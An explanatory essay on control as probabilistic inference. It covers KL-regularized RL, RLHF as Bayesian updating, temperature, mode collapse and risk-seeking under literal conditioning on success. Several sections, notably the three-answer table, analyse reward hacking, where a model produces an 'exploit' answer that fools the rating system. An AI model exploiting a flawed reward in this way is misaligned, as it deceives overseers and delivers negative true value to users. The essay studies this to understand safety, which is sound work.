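# Does Describing Control as Probabilistic Inference Change What an Agent Optimizes?

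## The claim and the mathematics behind it

Control as inference is a way of describing how an agent chooses what to do. The more familiar description, from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score), is that the agent picks whatever earns the highest score. In control as inference, we instead assume that the agent succeeds, then use Bayes' rule to work out what it probably did. The idea is about two decades old and has gone by several names, including Kalman duality, KL control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) has become its standard statement.

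Much of the appeal is practical, because statisticians have many tools for approximating the answers to inference problems, and each of them becomes a candidate learning algorithm, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Some authors also draw a conclusion about safety. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes building agents on active inference, a relative of control as inference that comes from neuroscience. He contrasts them with reward maximizers, which may exploit a badly specified reward to score highly in ways nobody wanted, a failure called reward hacking. Whether agents that infer are milder than agents that maximize depends on two quantities in the mathematics that the word "inference" does not specify.

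### Policy, reward, prior

In the simplest setting, an agent makes one choice with no later steps, such as a language model writing one answer to one question. A policy, π, is a probability distribution over the possible behaviours x, which here are the possible answers. A reward function, r, assigns each behaviour a number. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so r is usually a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true value of the behaviour. Any gap between the two is called reward misspecification. The prior, π0, which engineers also call the reference policy, is the distribution over behaviour before reward has any influence. For a language model, it would be the model after it has learned to predict text.

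The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its prior:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π0(x))

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a behaviour's probability under the policy and its probability under the prior, averaged over what the policy actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If a policy always gives an answer to which the prior assigned a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. If the prior probability was one in a million, it is 13.8 nats. The divergence depends on the answer's rarity only through the logarithm, which will be important below. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, state the usual convention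 that the divergence is infinite if the policy produces a behaviour with prior probability zero, so a policy with a finite penalty can only reweight what the prior already contains.

Put reward and divergence together and the result is the KL-regularized objective:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π, π0)

where E is the average over the policy's own behaviour. The number β, the temperature, fixes how much reward the agent must gain to justify one nat of departure from the prior.

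So far there is no inference in it. To bring some in, Levine adds an invented yes/no event, the optimality variable O, and stipulates that its probability rises exponentially with reward. With a temperature the stipulation reads

p(O = yes | x) = exp(r(x)/β)

A probability cannot exceed one, so rewards must not exceed zero, but this restriction costs little: if the rewards have a maximum, subtract it from all of them and nothing else changes. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution over behaviour on the assumption that O came out "yes":

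π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z

where Z, the sum of π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all behaviours, makes the probabilities add up to one. This posterior is the target distribution.

Levine grants that the choice of an exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, but defends it by the simple posterior that results. The *Survey* says more bluntly that the exponential is a modelling assumption, which authors choose so that the posterior will match regularized reinforcement learning. The correspondence between inference and control therefore comes from how "success" was defined, and is not a discovery about agents.

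### Why the two problems have one solution

Set the optimality variable aside and ask which policy maximizes J. Rearranging the formula for the target distribution gives the reward in terms of the two distributions, r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β·log Z. Substitute this into the objective:

J(π) = β·log Z + β·Σ π(x)·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) − β·Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π0(x))

The prior cancels between the two sums, and what remains is

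J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The policy that maximizes regularized reward is therefore exactly the posterior, and its score is β·log Z. (The divergence in this last line, from policy to target, is not the penalty in the objective, which runs from policy to prior. The two are easy to confuse.)

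The identity also holds away from the optimum. Of any two policies, the one with more regularized reward also has the smaller divergence to the posterior, so the two descriptions are equivalent even for a neural network that cannot represent π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, and describes the optimum as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) instead start from the probability of success and derive J as a lower bound on its logarithm, which leads them to interpret the fine-tuning of language models as a Bayesian update.

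Levine works with sequences of states and actions, with one optimality variable for each time step. When each action has a certain outcome, the posterior probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best sequence is also the most probable. When outcomes are random, exact conditioning gives a different and riskier answer. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which reduces the KL penalty to a bonus for entropy, the spread of the policy over its options. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) notes that soft actor-critic, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, uses this objective.

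Levine remarks that the uniform prior loses no generality, because one can fold any other prior into the reward. In the notation above, an agent with prior π0 and reward r has the same target as an agent with a uniform prior and reward r(x) + β·log π0(x). Describing an agent as having "only a prior" therefore does not show that it has no goals. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes the general point that a prior over desired states and a utility function are two ways to write the same thing. Conversely, for any prior π0 and any posterior π* with the same support, the reward β·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) produces that posterior from that prior, and it is unique up to an additive constant. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) makes the related observation that a posterior leaves the baseline of the reward to convention.

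### What the temperature does

Reward enters the target distribution only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature β. Levine therefore treats β as a convenience that does not make the method more general. A temperature of 0.1 cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Compare two behaviours, x and y, under the target:

π*(x)/π*(y) = (π0(x)/π0(y))·exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

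As β goes to infinity, the exponential goes to one, so only the prior odds remain and the agent behaves as it would without any reward. As β goes to zero, the exponential favours the higher-reward behaviour strongly enough to outweigh any fixed prior odds against it. The agent then chooses the highest-reward behaviour among those with non-zero prior probability, and if several tie, it chooses among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. The reward maximizer is therefore the limiting case of the inferring agent as β goes to zero.

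At β = 0.02, the factor exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the fiftieth power, as if the agent had received the same evidence fifty times and treated each copy as new. In a comment on *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, part of a series on the safety of predictive models, a reader suspects that reinforcement learning does something similar in practice. The reader suggests that the penalties used are much too weak for a proper Bayesian update, and that training resembles an update on an imaginary dataset containing fifty copies of every example.

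There is a right temperature in one special case. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward that is itself the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the optimality variable then means "this text is inoffensive", and the target is the prior conditioned on that fact. Any other temperature would give the evidence too much or too little weight. Hubinger and colleagues recommend constructing rewards this way where possible. A score from a learned rating model or a count of points in a game has no such interpretation, and Bayes' rule does not determine which β to use with it.

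### Three answers at several temperatures

Suppose the language model can give only three answers. The ordinary answer has prior probability 0.90, proxy reward 0 and true value 0. The good answer has prior probability 0.099, proxy reward 1 and true value 1. The exploit, an answer that fools the rating system, has prior probability 0.001, proxy reward 2 and true value −5.

To do the inference at β = 1, we first subtract the maximum reward, 2, which makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. The probabilities of a "yes" are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.122, 0.036 and 0.001, which add up to 0.159. The exploit's share of this total is 0.6%. The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following results.

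| Temperature β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (the prior) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 43% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | −1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −5.0 | 6.9 |

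Every row is an exact Bayesian posterior. Down to a temperature of about 0.5, the agent is mild in the sense its advocates intend. It improves on its prior, mostly by giving the good answer more often. Below that, the true value falls and turns negative at about β = 0.33, while the proxy reward continues to rise down the table. Researchers call this overoptimization.

Always giving the exploit incurs a penalty of 6.9β, the temperature times the logarithm of the exploit's rarity under the prior. Always giving the good answer incurs a penalty of 2.3β. The exploit earns one more unit of reward but incurs 4.6β more in penalty, so it scores higher only when β is below about 0.22. If the exploit were a million times rarer under the prior, at one chance in a billion, this threshold would fall to about 0.054. The threshold falls only by a factor of four because reward enters the exponent directly,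 while rarity enters as a logarithm.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the prior gives every action some probability, the regularized optimum does too, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the shrinking of a model's output to a few repeated responses. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice. In the last row of the table, all three answers still have positive probability, yet the model gives the exploit 996 times in a thousand.

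### The claim of mildness at its strongest

None of this refutes the claim, because careful versions of it do not depend on the word "inference". They start from a problem with plain maximization. A pure maximizer seeks only the highest reward, so it will give up any amount of ordinary good conduct for a behaviour that scores slightly higher. If the reward function contains errors, those that inflate a behaviour's score tend to occur among the highest scores. An agent that infers treats the reward as evidence, and when that evidence is finite, the prior still influences what the agent does.

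If rewards range over an interval of width R, no behaviour becomes more than exp(R/β) times as probable under the target as under the prior. In the example R is 2, so at β = 1 the limit is a factor of 7.4, and the exploit gains a factor of 6.3. Suppose that the prior accurately models decent human conduct and gives some catastrophic act one chance in a billion. The agent at β = 1 then commits it with a chance of at most 7.4 in a billion, however badly the designers have misjudged the act's reward within that range, and it never does anything to which the prior gives zero probability. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for the related reason that they limit the size of the update. They also observe that many rewards make sense only up to a point, beyond which nobody would want the agent to pursue them.

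*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, argues that the Bayesian view gives a principled justification for the KL term, which others had seen as a hack.

Stated like this, the claim of mildness is a small, useful theorem. It requires that the temperature not be small relative to the range of the rewards, that the prior rarely cause harm, and that the agent actually follow π*. At β = 0.1 in the example, the ceiling is exp(20), about 485 million, which is too high to be a useful limit. Korbak and colleagues grant that a learned reward model is always a proxy and that language models can exploit its mistakes. Their case for the Bayesian view rests more on diversity and fluency than on protection from a bad reward.

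### Three things that "inference" can mean

Disagreements about mildness often come down to which change, if any, an author has in mind when an agent "infers" its actions.

Describing control as inference may be a new description of the same objective. An engineer who already trains with a KL penalty can start calling the result a posterior, and by the identity above, every output will stay the same. Any argument that the renaming made the agent safer must therefore be wrong. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, made a related argument that agents that learn and act by minimizing prediction error would come to resemble the largely moral human behaviour in their data. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* replies that minimizing prediction error is a procedure, and that its effect depends on what is being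 predicted. If the agent compares its sensations with a model of how people behave, it imitates people, and is probably safe but not very useful. If it compares the state of the world with a state that a designer specified in advance, the same procedure can pursue any goal.

The inference objective may instead differ from the standard one. Levine says that his inference procedure optimizes expected reward plus entropy, whereas the standard objective is expected reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, draws the same contrast and adds that KL control holds the prior fixed while it optimizes the policy. This difference in objective changes behaviour. In the example, the pure maximizer has a true value of −5, while the agent at β = 1 has 0.20. The improvement comes from the penalty, which could be added without describing control as Bayesian inference. Lowering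 β could remove the benefit even if that description were kept.

An agent can either sample a behaviour from the posterior or choose the most probable one, and the two methods can give different results. At β = 0.25, the most probable answer is the good one, with a true value of 1, while an agent that samples averages −1.0. At β = 0.1, both methods give the exploit. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, find that researchers use the term "planning as inference" inconsistently, for several different computations.

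The word "inference" may also refer to a different algorithm for approximating the same target. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target from the method of reaching it, and list sampling methods alongside training. The simplest example is rejection sampling, which draws an answer from the prior, keeps it with probability exp(r/β) (after the maximum reward has been subtracted), and otherwise discards it and draws again. This produces π* exactly, without following a gradient, searching for a maximum or changing the prior. It keeps about one draw in six at β = 1 and about one in a thousand at β = 0.1, where 99.6% of the kept answers are exploits.

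Algorithms do differ in how they miss the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning (2026)* trains very small language models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, with a reward for valid output and a KL penalty at β = 0.02. Averaged over eight base models, 99.6% of the output was valid, but the total variation distance between the trained policies and the target was 0.70 (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap), although a policy of the same kind could have reached 0.36. The identity explains this gap, because at that temperature the penalty for an invalid string is 50 nats larger than for an equally likely valid one, while the penalty for always producing the same valid string, if the target gives that string a probability of 0.01, is only 4.6 nats. A model too simple to match the whole target therefore does best on this objective by concentrating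 on a small part of it, so we can learn little about the trained agent from the theorem about π*.

Judging an agent described as inferring its actions therefore requires knowing what distribution it is driven towards, what sets the temperature, and what the prior is. The answers may differ between a fine-tuned language model, a predictor retrained on its own successes, and an active inference agent.

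## Fine-tuning a language model described as a Bayesian update

Many developers adapt language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which text they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for departing from its original distribution. Korbak and colleagues argue that this last step is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning.

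### Why reward alone collapses the model

Without the penalty, the objective is only expected reward. A language model that writes a single text has no changing situation to respond to, so the optimal policy is to write the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They list cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward became repetitive and less fluent.

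Collapse happens even when many different texts earn the highest reward. In a 2021 experiment, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other, and the model ended up repeating "Paris" as often as possible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains that a pass/fail reward gives the same score to every policy whose outputs all pass, so the objective does not favour a varied policy over one that repeats a single passing text.

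Collapse is a different problem from reward hacking. Korbak and colleagues stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They add that nobody would want a model that writes only one text, even if that text were the best. They concede that a user may want only the best translation or summary, but argue that the full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because the single most probable output is often poor.

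### A target, and a way to reach it

With the penalty, the optimum is the posterior π*. Korbak and colleagues therefore divide alignment into a modelling step, where the designer chooses a target distribution, and an inference step, where an algorithm produces samples from that distribution or something close to it.

The target can also come from a yes-or-no rule instead of a numerical score. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The designer multiplies the prior by a function b(x), which is 0 for any text that contains a curse and 1 for any other, and rescales the result. Texts with curses then have probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. An engineer can reach this target by training a network towards it or by discarding every draft that contains a curse.

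Separating the steps helps to diagnose failures, since a model may behave badly because the target was wrong or because training failed to reach it. An engineer could even sample from a proposed target by generating drafts and discarding some, and look at the results before any training.

The paper acknowledges that its argument takes the reward model as given. In the studies it cites, annotators agreed with one another on only 68% to 72% of comparisons, which makes it doubtful that there is a single true preference for the reward to represent. The paper also says that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the temperature β. It also doesn't explain the observation that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the prior.

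### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues support their view with what they call a double dissociation. Maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence makes the model degenerate, whereas minimizing a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second case is Generative Distributional Control, a method that Khalifa and colleagues introduced, which achieves results comparable to KL-regularized training. They conclude that minimizing a divergence accounts for the success of RLHF, and that "reinforcement learning" is only another description of that minimization.

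The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Generative Distributional Control and KL-regularized training both have targets that include the prior, which plain reward maximization lacks. Generative Distributional Control still builds the designer's preferences into its target. Minimizing a divergence does not by itself prevent the exploit, since an algorithm that perfectly matched the target in the three-answer example at β = 0.1 would almost always give it.

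### What the penalty changes

The penalty changes what the agent optimizes, but calling fine-tuning a Bayesian update does not. Suppose two outputs both earn reward r, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. A policy that always produces the first output has a divergence of ln 2 from the prior, so it scores r − β·ln 2. A policy that chooses each output with equal probability has zero divergence and scores r. The even mixture therefore scores β·ln 2, or about 0.69β, higher than either output alone.

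No expected-utility maximizer whose utilities attach to outputs alone could have this preference. For such an agent, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of the two outcomes, and an average cannot exceed both. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalized objective can be rewritten as the expectation of a modified reward:

r′(x) = r(x) + β·(log π0(x) − log π(x))

The last term depends on the policy. The same output is worth β·ln 2 less when the agent had probability 1 of producing it than when it had probability 1/2. A utility function could represent this only if it depended on the agent's own probabilities as well as the output.

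The agent will also give up some reward for variety. If the second output's reward is δ lower than the first's, the coin toss still scores higher than always producing the first when δ is below 2β·ln 2, about 1.39β.

Whether this makes the agent safer depends on which outputs it mixes. Suppose an exploit has a thousand variants with equal rewards and equal prior probabilities. Spreading its output evenly over all of them, rather than producing only one, lowers the agent's penalty by 6.9β. The penalty then depends on the total prior probability of all the variants, so an exploit that can be phrased in many ways incurs a smaller penalty than the rarity of any one phrasing suggests.

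### Replies from readers

When Korbak posted the argument online, one commenter replied that a policy with no randomness is often the right goal, because a model should give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. The commenter granted that randomness can help when someone draws many answers from a model that has no memory of its earlier attempts. But the designer could then reward each answer for solving the problem given that the previous attempts had failed. Near-duplicates would get little reward, so the model would learn to vary its answers. The commenter regarded closeness to the original distribution as a shortcut, useful mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

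Another reader disagreed, arguing that people may never learn to judge reliably whether a complex answer is true. In that case, staying close to existing data is an important guard against optimizing for mistakes in their feedback. This reader added that a designer may want a model that predicts the world well, which would make closeness to the data part of the goal. The feedback would then select a conditional distribution from the predictor. This interpretation depends on the hypothesis that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor.

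The first commenter is right if the highest-scoring answer is the best one, and the second is right if reward errors are concentrated among the highest scores, as in the three-answer example. Adding diversity to the reward doesn't help with such errors, because a reward for novelty would favour varied exploits as readily as varied good answers.

Another objection is that agents need an optimal policy rather than a model of a distribution over texts. A model that queries a search engine or holds a conversation must respond to what it observes, and future systems will probably act over many steps. Korbak answered that such a policy can be treated as a collection of distributions, one for each situation. He granted that reward maximization would collapse each distribution onto its best action, and that this is arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning. He thought the disagreement depended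 on whether the language model is meant to be a decision-maker or a model of texts. Staying near the original distribution may be only a means to an end for a decision-maker, but it may have value of its own for a conversational store of human knowledge.

One commenter expected that, with careful tuning, engineers could drop the separate KL penalty, because PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm they often use for RLHF, already limits how much the policy changes at each update. That may work for short training runs. But a per-update limit restricts only how fast the policy changes, so after enough updates the policy can still end up arbitrarily far from the prior.

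### Forward and reverse divergence

Because the KL divergence is not symmetric, there are two ways to measure how far a policy π is from a chosen target π*. The reverse divergence, KL(π, π*), averages over the policy's outputs and is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under the target. The forward divergence, KL(π*, π), averages over the target's outputs and is large when the policy rarely produces outputs that are common under the target.

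Suppose the target gives two good answers, A and B, with equal probability and nonsense 1% of the time, and that a limited model can learn only one of two policies:

| | A | B | Nonsense | Reverse divergence (nats) | Forward divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Broad policy | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

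Training on the reverse divergence selects the narrow policy, so textbooks call this divergence mode-seeking. They call the forward divergence mass-covering because training on it selects the broad policy. Neither divergence is milder in general. The broad policy preserves both good answers but produces nonsense half of the time.

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so minimizing either one leads a sufficiently flexible model to the same policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target that has several peaks. Fitting a bell curve to it produces the textbook contrast between the two divergences, while a flexible distribution matches the target well under either.

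The identity in the previous section showed that KL-regularized training minimizes the reverse divergence, which is an average over the policy's own outputs and so is easy to sample. The forward divergence requires samples from the target, which are hard to get. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes minimizing the forward divergence as ideal but intractable, and approximates it within small groups of answers. For each prompt, the method samples a group from the current policy, calculates how the target would divide its probability among those answers, and moves the policy towards that division. The comparison still omits any answer that the policy never samples.

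The choice of divergence also determines which targets are possible. The cursing filter gives some texts zero probability, whereas a standard language model gives every text a positive probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the reverse divergence to such a target is therefore infinite for every standard language model, so it can't be used to compare them. KL-regularized training can only target softened versions of the filter, which approach it as β goes to zero. The forward divergence remains finite, so a method that uses it can target the filter directly.

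Lowering β to get closer to the filtered distribution can have the opposite effect if the model cannot represent the target exactly. The same work compares candidate policies over five outputs, three of them valid. One policy produces valid outputs 93% of the time and almost preserves their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but produces a single output 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the KL-regularized objective, although it is much further from the filtered distribution, because the five-point gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety.

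### Whether the target is diverse at all

Korbak and colleagues say the Bayesian view explains how KL-regularized training preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues challenge this. They find that with common settings, even a perfectly optimized policy would put most of its probability on one kind of answer, because the target distribution does. Better algorithms or more computing power would then only bring the policy closer to that narrow target.

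One cause is a low temperature. If two answers are equally likely under the prior and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a temperature of β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, the answer with the higher reward becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as probable as the other. A reward model's scores are seldom accurate enough to justify such a large preference.

The other cause is the prior. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the target as under the prior, at any temperature β. For example, if the original model gives one correct method fifteen times as often as another, the target does too when their rewards are equal. The two become equally likely only if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the prior ratio.

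GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. Preserving a skewed prior is a failure by that standard, but someone who wants the prior as a safeguard would want the penalty to preserve it.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was trained to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of temperatures and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The paper's conference abstract attributes such collapse to the objective, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". The experiment supports only part of that claim. Because both numbers earn the same reward, the objective's exact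 target distribution keeps the original model's odds between them, so it cannot explain a run that settled on 2, the less likely number. Some of the collapse must have happened because training failed to reach that target.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the tendency to collapse to the expected-reward term, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The penalty can then serve only to keep the policy near the prior.

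GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy also changes the reward. They set a threshold for a good answer and choose the most probable answer above it as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. This cancels the prior exactly, so all answers above the threshold become equally probable under the target. With this change, many runs of the experiment with the two numbers produced 1 and 2 about equally often while still earning the reward. This result supports the commenter who wanted diversity written into the reward.

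But cancelling the prior also removes its protection against rare exploits. In the three-answer example, with a threshold that both the good answer and the exploit pass, the method raises the exploit's probability under the target from 0.6% to about 19% at β = 1, because its rarity no longer counts against it. At β = 0.1, the method lowers that probability from 99.6% to about 50%, because the exploit gets no credit for its higher score. Whether the more diverse target is safer therefore depends on whether the prior or the reward had more influence on the original target at the chosen temperature.

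### Sampling the posterior without retraining

If the target is separate from the method of reaching it, we should be able to get the effects of reinforcement learning without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on proprietary models, whose users can send prompts but cannot change the weights. The prior is the frozen model's distribution over trajectories, which are whole sequences of steps in a task. The target is the posterior π* over trajectories, where r is each trajectory's total reward.

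The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, typically 15. Each copy carries a weight, which the method updates after every step:

new weight = old weight × exp(V(new state) − V(old state) + r(old state)/β)

Here V is a value function. In the exact theory, it is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the frozen model's possible continuations, with reward counted from the current state onwards. At selected steps, the method resamples the copies in proportion to their weights, so promising copies tend to replace unpromising ones. As the number of copies grows, the weighted collection approaches the posterior. In practice, Hwang and colleagues train a smaller language model on trial runs to predict the remaining reward, and use its predictions in place of the exact V.

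On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using Llama-3.2-11B scored 0.159 with a single attempt. Picking the best of 15 independent attempts raised this to 0.562, and Agentic Monte Carlo reached 0.625. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Agentic Monte Carlo with 25 trajectories and the small model Qwen-2.5-3B outperformed published results for the same model trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common KL-regularized algorithm. On the crafting game TextCraft with GPT-5.1, however, it scored 0.790, against 0.889 for the best of 15 independent attempts. The authors suspect that the value function discarded some trajectories that would have succeeded.

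These scores are for the highest-reward trajectory in each batch, so they include a final maximization step that is not part of posterior sampling. A trajectory drawn at random according to the weights would test the posterior more fairly, and it can never score higher than the best in its batch.

The experiments show that the search for reward can take place entirely outside the language model. GPT-5.1's weights did not change, yet the combined system favoured trajectories with more reward. If the reward had a flaw, the resampling step would multiply the copies that were about to exploit it, just as training would strengthen the same behaviour. The small number of copies offers some protection, since an action that the frozen model takes once in a million attempts will rarely appear among 15 candidates. This protection weakens as users sample more trajectories.

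## Conditioning on success when luck or ignorance is involved

A language model that writes a single text chooses every word of it, so conditioning on success changes only the probabilities of the model's own choices. Most agents also depend on things they don't choose, such as a customer's reply or a roll of the dice. Lucky rolls make success more likely, so conditioning on success raises the probability assigned to lucky rolls as well as changing the probabilities of the agent's actions. Taken literally, inference then gives the agent a different and riskier objective than ordinary KL-regularized training does.

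### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 3 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 1. The prior gives each action a probability of one half, and the temperature β is 1.

The probability of success after an action is proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over the action's possible outcomes. For the safe action this is e³, or 20.1. For the gamble it is 0.1·e¹⁰ + 0.9·e⁰, or about 2,203. The literal posterior therefore gives the gamble a probability of 99%. If the agent gambles, conditioning on success also raises the probability of the high reward from its true value of 10% to 99.96%.

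In effect, the agent assigns each action the value

β·log E[exp(r/β)]

where E averages over the environment's chances. This is 3 for the safe action and 7.7 for the gamble. If we instead keep the dice at their true odds and give each action its expected reward, the weights are e³ and e¹, and the agent gambles only 12% of the time.

Levine explains the inflated value by treating literal inference as an optimization in which the agent can alter the environment's probabilities as well as its own, at a price in KL divergence. Making a one-in-ten win certain costs log 10, or 2.3 nats, and 10 − 2.3 is 7.7. A real agent cannot buy better dice, so it pays for the optimism when it acts:

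| Temperature β | Gambles under the literal posterior | Average reward | Gambles with the dice held fixed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (the prior) | 50% | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 46% | 2.07 | 45% | 2.10 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.00 | 38% | 2.24 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.02 | 12% | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.8% | 2.96 |

Below a temperature of about 4, the literal posterior does worse than the prior. This can't be seen from the posterior alone. At β = 1, the average reward under the posterior is 9.9, because it includes the lucky dice.

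As β goes to zero, the value of an action approaches its best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. At β = 1, the agent prefers the gamble to the safe action if the chance of winning is more than about one in 1,150. At β = 0.5, one chance in 1.2 million is enough. The zero-temperature limit is therefore no longer the ordinary reward maximizer, which would choose the action with the best average reward and take the 3.

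An agent that follows the literal posterior is not mild in any useful sense, because the size of the possible loss hardly affects whether it takes the gamble. If the reward is −100 whenever the gamble fails, the average reward falls to −89, yet at β = 1 the agent still chooses the gamble 99% of the time. With the dice held fixed, the probability of choosing it is about one in 10⁴⁰.

Holding the dynamics fixed, meaning the probabilities with which the environment responds to each action, and optimizing only the policy removes the risk-seeking. Levine shows that each action's value then includes the ordinary average of the values of the states that may follow. The result is a variational approximation, the closest match to the posterior that the agent can achieve by changing its own behaviour. Its objective is the familiar KL-regularized one, so the version of control as inference that avoids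 risk-seeking only approximates exact conditioning.

"Closest" depends here on the choice of divergence, because the target includes loaded dice and no policy can match it. Minimizing the reverse divergence gives the agent that gambles 12% of the time, and minimizing the forward divergence gives the one that gambles 99% of the time. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, derive both from a single objective with two separate penalties. With rewards in place of their costs, it is

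E[r] − β·KL(policy, prior) − β′·KL(imagined dynamics, true dynamics)

where the expected reward is taken under the imagined dynamics. Setting β′ equal to β gives exactly the literal posterior. Forbidding any change to the dynamics gives the repaired objective. In the example, with β kept at 1, the agent gambles half the time when β′ is 4 and about 20% of the time when it is 10. A negative β′ makes the agent plan for unfavourable dice instead, so it becomes risk-averse. If every action has a certain outcome, β′ makes no difference.

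Bhole and colleagues show that the equal setting makes the equations for the values linear, so an engineer can estimate the values by simulating the prior policy and can combine the solutions of simpler problems. But β was introduced to set how far a policy may move from its prior, and there is no reason for the same number to determine the agent's attitude to risk.

### Imitating lucky successes

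A Decision Transformer is a sequence model trained on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward that followed. To use it, an engineer specifies a high reward, and the model predicts the actions that usually precede a reward that high. The method uses no temperature or exponential, but it still conditions on an outcome that may have been due to luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a choice between three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles with negative average rewards. The training data came from an agent that chose at random. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so among the records with a reward of exactly 1, a third contain that gamble and two thirds contain the safe action. An agent that imitates those records perfectly earns an average of −2.5 × 1/3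 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17. More data cannot help, because conditioning on a reward of 1 removes the records in which the gamble loses.

The researchers also built two harder tests. In one, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that fails to use the rightmost column 20% of the time. Part of the data came from a player that always dropped its pieces in that column, and so could win when the opponent failed to use it. In the other, the agent plays a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score in all three tests is 1.

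| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

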